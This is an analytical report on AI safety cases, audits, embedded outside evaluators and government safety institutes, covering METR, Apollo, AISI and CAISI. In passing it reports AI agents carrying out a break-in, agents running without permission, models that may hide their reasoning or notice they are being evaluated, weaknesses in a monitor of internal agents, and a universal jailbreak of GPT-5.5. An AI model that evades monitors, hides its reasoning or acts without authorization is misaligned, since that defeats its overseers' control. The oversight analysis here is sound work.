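Anthropic lists four limitations: its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow, evaluation awareness might be more common than it thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. It also concedes that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

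This concession matters because several layers of protection can fail at once if they rest on the same false assumption. Suppose three protections each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that models can hide what they are doing, and that all three protections fail if they can. The chance of total failure is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. In this example, making any one protection more reliable would hardly help, so the company should put most of its effort into testing the shared assumption.

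Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic discloses elsewhere in the report that it exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure during training. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that a grader will score highly. That would weaken the evidence for Claim 1, since Anthropic relies heavily on written reasoning to detect misalignment. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this when it could have left it out. But the disclosure is also a reason to treat Claim 1, which Anthropic presents as one of the foundations of its argument, as the most doubtful part.

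### What METR's reviewers found

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, and its most useful criticism came in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February report that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

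Much of the evidence came from a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

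Such evidence is not available when a company has to decide whether to release a model. A company that reaches the right conclusion for poor reasons may get the next one wrong. The February conclusion didn't extend to more capable models, and METR notes in its updated review that the report did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

METR also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it. This had become the more important issue by November, when METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the automated-research threshold.

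The misalignment section got a lighter check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but didn't alter their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the company's argument can find a claim that doesn't follow, but they are unlikely to find evidence the company overlooked. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

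METR had much more information for the 2025 pilot. Anthropic answered its questions in writing and in interviews, and shared an internal review by its own stress-testing team. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but disputed the claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR argued that a model might act on a bad goal almost by instinct, without any reasoning that needed hiding. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had changed its report in response. METR also wanted Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic's later admission about Claim 1 partly meets this request.

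### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Most early work on AI safety cases concerned the decision to release a finished model. The Hugging Face break-in showed that a model can do damage before release. On 28 September 2026, while its most capable models were paused, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offers early guidelines on technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. It describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". OpenAI admitted that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

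In November, OpenAI introduced safety cases as part of its risk management. It also began to require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. These reviews help because a model that is acceptable in a sealed test environment can be unacceptable on an employee's computer.

A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release because the model keeps changing during the run. A test from last week may understate what the model can do today, so an inability argument can become outdated before the run ends. The company therefore has to rely more on containment and on a rule for stopping the run if the model improves faster than expected. The July break-in illustrates this need, because OpenAI had underestimated the model that carried it out.

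### Paper safety

Safety engineers have long known that a safety case can become a way of reassuring the people who write it. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for some thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

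Anthropic also argues from experience that earlier models did not show severe pervasive misalignment. This inference is weaker than the one made for the Nimrod, because Anthropic is reasoning from less capable models to a more capable one. Claim 3 has other support, but the Nimrod case is a good reason not to give a clean history much weight.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, has argued that the form itself encourages this mistake. People asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't, a tendency known as confirmation bias. Leveson would have engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe. The bias could be particularly strong at an AI company, where a successful safety case allows the author's colleagues to release a product they have spent months building. It could be stronger still if regulators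 accept safety cases as proof of legal compliance, a use that *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests governments consider.

Feakins and colleagues cite a related objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout a system's life. A badly done safety case results in what they call "paper safety", an exercise that merely confirms what a company has already decided.

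Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing out that nuclear power and aviation use them, but leave out much of what those industries do. The usual AI argument is that testers looked for dangerous behavior before release and didn't find it. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions from the first design onward, and passing flight tests is only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start much earlier, for example by changing training methods to limit knowledge useful for weapons, or by considering, before they build a new kind of model, whether its reasoning would be harder to read. They also reject the idea that arguments about an organization's culture matter only for weak systems. A company whose staff are afraid to report problems seems more dangerous with a powerful model than with a weak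 one.

AI developers can answer part of this criticism by pointing out that they have nothing like the physics that aircraft engineers rely on, so their safety arguments must depend more on testing. This justifies weaker evidence about design, but not ignoring design until the model is finished. OpenAI's move toward safety cases for training suggests that it agrees.

Leveson's objection is harder to answer, but a company can reduce the bias by having people with no stake in the release look for flaws, and by publishing the doubts they raise. The 2025 pilot shows that this can improve a report. Some AI researchers would go further and have reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the company's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant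 them to replace safety cases. This history doesn't show that using both would fail for AI, and requiring a risk case would at least give someone the job of finding evidence that the company's authors have a reason to miss.

An outside reviewer is not enough by itself. The defense company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that it had accepted BAE's work without reading BAE's reports.

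## Audits and embedded outside evaluators

Anyone who wants outsiders to check AI companies has to settle what the checkers must do before the public relies on them, to avoid another failure like QinetiQ's. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "audit" strictly, to mean an outside check of a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information.

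Suppose a company claims that it monitors every AI agent working on its own computers. To check this, an auditor first needs a standard for what counts as monitoring, which could mean a person reading every transcript or a program that raises an alarm within a day. The auditor also needs the logs and a list of the agents, which companies don't publish. It must be independent, so that it loses nothing by reporting that half the agents ran unwatched. And it must be free to publish that finding, or at least to tell the public that it can't vouch for the claim.

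An outsider who has access but no standard to assess against is conducting an investigation, and the conclusion depends on their judgement. If the company can also suppress the result, the work is closer to consulting. By these criteria, most outside work on frontier models has not been auditing. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

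Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an unreleased model can still do harm and testing one model can't show who can switch off its safeguards. Their contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would all get more work if audits became common. Even so, the July break-in supports their argument, because the agents involved were still in testing.

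### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much the auditor must accept without checking. Brundage and colleagues sort them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The claim about monitoring every agent can illustrate what an auditor might do at each level, though the example is not theirs.

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly examines particular systems and relies heavily on information from the company. The auditor might test the monitoring program on a few agents, confirm that the alarms work, and accept the company's word that the program runs everywhere else. A good result gives some confidence in the program but little in the company.

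At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses risks across the company. The auditor might compare the monitoring logs with the list of agents and ask staff which people can turn the monitor off. These checks would probably catch an unintentional gap in coverage or a careless exaggeration.

An AAL-3 auditor assumes even less and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. It might look for agents missing from the company's list by searching records of computing use that the company did not select. A determined company might still deceive the auditor. The auditor can rule out deception about anything important only at AAL-4, which in this example means being sure that the company has no hidden computers and has not forged its logs.

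Brundage and colleagues think every frontier developer should begin with AAL-1 and the leading companies should soon reach AAL-2. They think nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, and they call for research and early trials. The lack of such audits is a problem for any agreement between rivals to pause. The agreement might need assurance close to AAL-4, because a company that gains by continuing in secret has a strong reason to deceive inspectors.

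In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated the best existing practice AAL-1. METR's later work at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, since METR used internal data and staff interviews to study the company's research as a whole. But METR worked from records that Anthropic supplied and had no agreed standard to check them against.

### The terms on which outsiders work

Until 2026, most outside testers had access to a model for a short time before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with them. Testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and the contracts treated an unreleased model's output as confidential. Testers also needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, even if they had seen something alarming in such a model. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several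 testers have published their work after this review.

METR negotiated better terms for its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which of their confidential facts METR could use in a public report, but they could not veto the report itself. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started running on their own, without permission, on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation hard to shut down.

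In October, six METR employees began working inside Anthropic with what the company calls employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they have company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) says that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto publication of their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

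OpenAI's arrangements with outside evaluators differ by organization. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a team of six from Apollo Research that will work inside the company for four months. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models.

| | Access | Payment | Redaction and veto | Withdrawal |
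|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief testing before release (OpenAI's 2025 terms) | Early model versions; sometimes fewer safeguards, written reasoning or unpublished results | OpenAI offers money or free model use, which testers may decline; payment never depends on the result | OpenAI must approve publications | Not covered in the published contract excerpts |
| METR's four-company pilot (February to March 2026) | Most capable internal models with their raw reasoning; confidential facts about abilities, use and monitoring | METR accepts no money, only free model use | Companies could redact or anonymize their own information but not veto the report | A company could leave silently at any point before approving use of its information |
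| METR at Anthropic (from October 2026) | Employee-like access for six people | METR accepts no money, only free model use | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | Access depends on Anthropic's continued consent |
| OpenAI's four assessors (from November 2026) | Varies; can include model versions, source code, training data, monitoring systems and selected staff | METR accepts no money; OpenAI's 2025 terms offered payment to all outside assessors | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Voluntary; Apollo's pilot lasts four months |

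The pilot's most serious weakness was that a company could join, receive an unwelcome private report and leave without readers ever knowing. METR also disclosed redactions only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These concessions were reasonable for getting four competitors to take part in an untested process, but a financial auditor could not justify them.

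Apollo's terms at OpenAI are better on paper. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumors, but an employee's account of a problem may never reach the public. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can report the refusal.

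Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman pledged on 12 September. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company could meet that broader pledge while letting evaluators see far less than an employee can.

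### How fast is Anthropic's research moving?

METR's November assessment is the best example so far of what outsiders can learn from inside a company. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which bears on whether the company had crossed its automated-research threshold. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, mostly before METR's employee-like access began. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

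Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR received benchmark results for unreleased models and learned when most employees had begun using them. It did not request or receive the models themselves, so it depended on Anthropic's measurements of their capabilities.

METR's main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that Anthropic's models had risen on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

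The interval understates the real uncertainty, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are relative to one another, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no change in pace, to 2.9, which would mean the pace had nearly tripled. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow in the older period, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration.

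Data on unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the data on public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic released Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. That explanation no longer fits when the internal models are included. An outsider without access to the company's records could not have made this comparison.

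Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They were much less sure how much of the acceleration came from AI, and roughly guessed 80%, although they thought other factors had played a large role in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

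These figures help to explain why METR's estimate sounds so different from Anthropic's statement in August. Benzinga (2026) describes Anthropic as saying that its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR compared Anthropic's progress with its own past. If progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, the rate without AI would have been:

1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18

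Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives about 1.6, so progress would be about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic could therefore be progressing nearly twice as fast as it used to, even though AI had not doubled its speed. This simple calculation adds AI's contribution to that of the other causes, and the 80% is only a guess, but it shows that the choice of comparison matters as much as the measurement. Anthropic's threshold mainly concerns progress relative to the past, so METR's comparison is more relevant.

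The dates also differ, since Anthropic's August report covered its models as of July and METR's assessment described October. But METR also objected to the August report's wording. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", because one of Anthropic's private figures implied 1.97. METR could make this criticism only because it had read the private version.

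The public still can't check much of METR's reasoning. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are missing too.

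Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies move faster. This is a better excuse for secrecy than most companies have, because a rival that learned to speed up its own research would add to the danger. But only Anthropic can evaluate that excuse. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report but thinks Congress should demand to see the full version. That would let someone other than Anthropic judge whether the secrecy was necessary, without giving the details to competitors.

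### Can invited evaluators hold a company to account?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR shares a research center with some of those companies' staff. Accountants would usually be barred from auditing someone they had lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under similar rules.

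METR's best answer to doubts about its independence is how it is funded. METR says on its website that it takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals, whereas financial auditors normally take fees from the companies they audit. METR also has a policy of disclosing any conflicts of interest it can't remove. During the November assessment, one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

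Even if an evaluator refuses a company's money, it can still depend on the company for access. METR can't study Anthropic's research without Anthropic's cooperation. It acknowledged that maintaining good relationships affected how it designed the pilot and how hard it pushed back on redactions, and it noted in November that criticizing redactions could affect its future access.

The supervisors who sometimes work inside banks are employed by a regulator, so a bank can't remove them for writing an unwelcome report. AI companies can remove embedded evaluators, so Dario Amodei's comparison of the two is misleading on this point. A law giving evaluators a right of entry would do more for METR's independence than any further rule about its staff's romantic relationships.

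METR's record still counts against the strongest form of Gyges's charge. It published a conclusion less comfortable than Anthropic's own two weeks before Anthropic went public, and its May review had accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the evidence Anthropic gave for it. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and that one researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR has shown that it will publish bad news, but it has not shown that it could do so if a company decided to stop it.

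Companies also choose their assessors and what those assessors examine. OpenAI selected its four assessors, and Goodfire's work shows how easily an assessment can become a service to the client. That work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down an acquisition offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence. Contract work on safety can be useful, but the public shouldn't count it as an audit.

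A company's control over the scope of an audit is harder to notice. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. There may have been an innocent reason, but a company's records can show how it uses its computers, so this was one of the easier parts of the assessment to verify.

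Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to limit companies' influence over their auditors. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping for an agreeable auditor. People moving between companies and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait before starting the new job. A body with government-approved standards could accredit auditors and remove the bad ones, much as the board created after Enron inspects financial auditors. They also want new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. None of these measures requires a breakthrough in AI research, yet companies adopted embedded evaluators before agreeing on even a standard contract.

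The shortage of qualified people will take longer to fix. METR lists 27 technical staff. Six people at a single company equal more than a fifth of that total, and METR is also working at OpenAI. AI companies want to hire the people who understand frontier training well enough to examine it, as the job offer during the November assessment shows. A large firm such as Accenture can supply more staff, but Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

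Outsiders can do useful work without matching a company's resources. To learn how dangerous its open model gpt-oss could become if misused, OpenAI trained it to be as harmful as an attacker might want. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat this, so OpenAI asked them to review its methods and results instead. Their recommendations led OpenAI to change the final training process. A few good reviewers can cover more companies this way, provided that they trust each company's account of what it did. An AAL-1 audit involves the same trust, which is least suitable when a company is under pressure to hide something.

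A bad audit could leave people worse informed than no audit. How much a clean report should reassure anyone depends on how often the auditor would have found a problem. If a share r of companies have a serious hidden problem, and the auditor detects such problems with probability d and never raises a false alarm, the chance that a company with a clean report still has one is:

r(1 − d) / (r(1 − d) + 1 − r)

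Suppose one company in five has a serious problem. If an auditor finds half of such problems, a clean report lowers the chance that the company has one from 20% to about 11%. If the auditor finds nine in ten, it falls to about 2.4%. Both auditors might issue the same clean report, so readers need to know how thorough the work was. Assurance levels give them a rough idea, though nobody has measured what share of serious problems an AI audit finds.

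Favorable audit reports also become outdated. METR expected AI agents to get substantially better at sustaining an operation outside human control in the months after its pilot, so by summer the pilot's conclusion was a poor guide to current models. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and want those conclusions to expire automatically when the conditions change. A new model or a serious incident would trigger another review, and software would monitor for smaller changes between reviews.

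Follow-up also matters when evaluators find problems. Bot Mutiny describes a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found weaknesses in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's claim.

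### Evidence before verification

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks much of this debate overlooks more basic problems. Companies have not made claims about loss of control that are precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model can score well on an alignment benchmark because its training taught it to pass that benchmark, so an auditor who verified the score would not learn whether the model was safe.

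Cotra proposes that outside evaluators work more like scientists. They would choose a question that matters for the risk, look for many kinds of evidence about it, and publish as much of it as they could. Readers would have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could draw their own conclusions from the results. Cotra says METR came fairly close to this in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, though it didn't publish its prompts or code.

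Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which they can rarely do through private conversations with competitors. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from faster development, could help write the standards. Anyone could judge an evaluator's work, making it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly evaluators.

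METR's November assessment falls well short of this ideal because of the redactions. Even Cotra, a METR employee and expert on the subject, had to rely on her colleagues' judgement of evidence she hadn't seen.

The case for auditing now is that auditors can check many important claims without a science of AI control. For example, they can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether monitoring covered every agent, and who could copy the model weights. Brundage and colleagues also point out that financial auditors and outside security testers already handle confidential information under controlled terms. Auditors who wait for settled standards may have no trained staff and no established right of access when those standards arrive.

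Apollo's assessment at OpenAI combines the two approaches. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can make real progress on the third claim now, because checking it partly involves searching records. The fourth concerns behavior that may not have been seen yet, so Apollo will have to produce new evidence before there is much to verify.

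Cotra's argument is stronger on whether a model is safe, while Brundage and colleagues' is stronger on whether a company did what it promised. Cotra doesn't object to auditing itself, and both kinds of work need the same access, so companies have no reason to delay either one until the other is ready.

The harder conflict is between publishing evidence and keeping secrets. Evidence about what speeds up Anthropic's research could help a rival do the same. Showing it only to a regulator would avoid that, but would sacrifice the scientific scrutiny Cotra wants. Evidence about how well a monitor catches misbehaving agents would do little to help a competitor build a more capable model, though some of it could help attackers or teach future models what to avoid. Competition alone therefore doesn't justify redacting safety failures as heavily as research methods.

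## What government safety institutes do

METR and Apollo Research can examine an AI company only while the company allows it. A government could require access by law. Britain opened the first state safety institute in 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries. But most of these institutes also need a company's permission to examine it.

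Government institutes still have some advantages over a nonprofit, including classified knowledge of threats. A private evaluator can test a model on published laboratory methods, but it doesn't know which weapons the intelligence agencies think a hostile group is pursuing. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with other parts of the American government to test whether the model could help expert biologists in scenarios that matter for national security. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.5*, reports that CAISI found no broad increase in dangerous biological ability over a version of GPT-5 without refusals.

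An institute also earns nothing when a model goes on sale. This is mainly an advantage over paid testers, since METR refuses company money too. But governments have their own economic interests, and a minister who wants an AI company to invest in Britain has a reason not to embarrass it.

The clearest advantage of being part of government is direct access to people with power. In April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, British ministers wrote to business leaders about the model. Their *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* warned that AISI, the British institute, had found it substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had assessed before. A nonprofit could have published the same result, but few company boards would have read it. In September, AISI's Jade Leung also became security adviser to the AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office,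 according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

AISI used that line again on 29 November, when its directors sent the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). BriefTea's *Burnham pushes 2027 AI safety deal after DWP cyber attack* summarizes the letter as warning that AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to control it. The next day Burnham told MPs that attackers had probably used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions. He wants countries to ratify global rules at the G20 summit in Manchester. *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* notes that his government had until then been more lenient on AI than the rest of Europe (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026).

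AISI can alarm a prime minister, but it can't stop a company from releasing a system. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This is only a request for now, but the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which includes the statement, also promises to legislate "wherever necessary".

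### Britain's AI Security Institute

The companies whose models AISI tests helped persuade the government to create it. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis in Downing Street. He recalls in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even them. He announced the institute at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It grew from just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 technical staff by 2025, when its budget of about £66 million a year and its staffing made it by far the largest body of its kind.

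AISI is a research organization inside a government department and has no statutory powers. It moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, when the government broke up the science and technology department that had housed it, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records a question in the House of Lords about giving AISI binding regulatory functions. The government replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. That is reasonable for a hiring tool or a medical device, but no existing regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model before anyone uses it. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) reported in May that the government's program for the following year contained no AI bill.

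The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported that the institute would also gain a team to research criminal misuse. In a statement to Parliament, Kyle said that the new name better reflected priorities the institute had always had, and that its work did not center on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias.

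AISI's later work mostly supports Kyle over the critics who feared that "security" would narrow the institute to spies and hackers. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by its director at the time, lists research on models that hide their abilities, a benchmark for self-replication, and a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants. By February 2026 AISI's fund for alignment research had reached £27 million and supported 60 projects. The November letter was also about control. The institute's focus did narrow to exclude bias and discrimination, which Kyle left to other parts of his department, but AISI had never done much on either.

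### How GPT-5.5 went through testing

By the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models. GPT-5.5 is one of the better documented cases.

Access to a company's models starts with a general agreement. The British government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Cohere, and Beaumont says each includes a commitment to work with AISI. Such memoranda state intentions and aren't legally binding. The company then chooses what to provide for each model. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave AISI a version representative of the one it planned to launch and another that refused fewer requests.

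Some of AISI's own staff measured what the model could do in a cyberattack, using puzzles and simulated networks. They allowed up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a puzzle and 100 million for each attempt at a network. Performance was still improving at those limits, so an attacker with a larger budget might get more out of the model. Other staff attacked the safeguards. After six hours, these experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied.

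OpenAI gives no dates for AISI's work, but it says that SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested the model's biology capabilities from 2 to 9 April. SecureBio tested versions that differed slightly from the one released later that month. If AISI's schedule was similar, it had only days to test the model.

AISI then reported its findings to OpenAI, which changed its safeguards in response to the jailbreak. OpenAI summarized AISI's results in the system card, and AISI published its own account of the model's cyber abilities. Outsiders can therefore compare the two accounts, which isn't possible when only the developer publishes.

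OpenAI fixed the jailbreak, but no rule required it to do so or to wait while AISI checked the repair.

### Who decides what a result means

AISI couldn't check the repair because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group had concluded that the safeguards were sufficient, and the company released the model publicly.

OpenAI's evidence was that its own outside testers had also found jailbreaks, and that the launch configuration blocked every serious one they had verified. This shows that OpenAI fixed the problems those testers found, but it is much weaker evidence of what a new team would find with another six hours. AISI has found ways past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

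Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, argued that no frontier developer should decide whether its own model is safe to release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, while Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, which had similar cyber abilities, from the general public. Hashim pointed out that nothing would have stopped Anthropic from releasing its model too. He granted that GPT-5.5 might be perfectly safe, since OpenAI filters answers, monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts.

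The capability results were also open to interpretation. In one of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI judged that the model might be able to attack a small, poorly defended business from start to finish once it had been given access to the network. It added that the simulation had no active defenders and that the model had failed a separate simulation of an industrial control system.

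OpenAI rated the model High rather than Critical for cyber risk. The rating was correct under the definition OpenAI had written, because Critical requires attacks on "hardened" targets and AISI's network was weakly defended. But a government responsible for thousands of poorly defended schools and clinics might reasonably have set a lower threshold.

Ten attempts are also too few to show whether GPT-5.5 was better or worse than the best model on that network, which had succeeded three times in ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. CAISI found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on its benchmarks, but its experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they worked with the model themselves. Someone could therefore quote AISI to call the model a breakthrough, or CAISI to call it routine, without misrepresenting anything.

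Whether a government should have a veto is a hard question, because an understaffed office could delay useful software for months, including software that defenders need. The GPT-5.5 case can be addressed without answering it. OpenAI could have sent AISI a correctly configured version and waited for it to attempt the jailbreak again, which would probably have taken days. A rule could give whoever finds a universal jailbreak a short, fixed period to test the repair. This would burden developers little and leave the final decision with them, and the public would at least know what risk the developers had accepted.

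### The American center

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology. That agency, part of the Commerce Department, sets measurement standards and has no power to regulate. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its mission changed more than the British institute's had. CAISI tests American models, by voluntary agreement, for demonstrable risks to national security such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also assesses foreign models, particularly Chinese ones, and is supposed to guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad.

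Those duties conflict. The US aviation regulator once had to promote air travel as well as police it, until Congress removed the promotional duty in 1996 after a fatal crash raised doubts about the regulator's oversight. CAISI's conflict is milder because it has no licensing power to compromise, but a body that defends an industry abroad will find it awkward to announce that one of the industry's products is dangerous.

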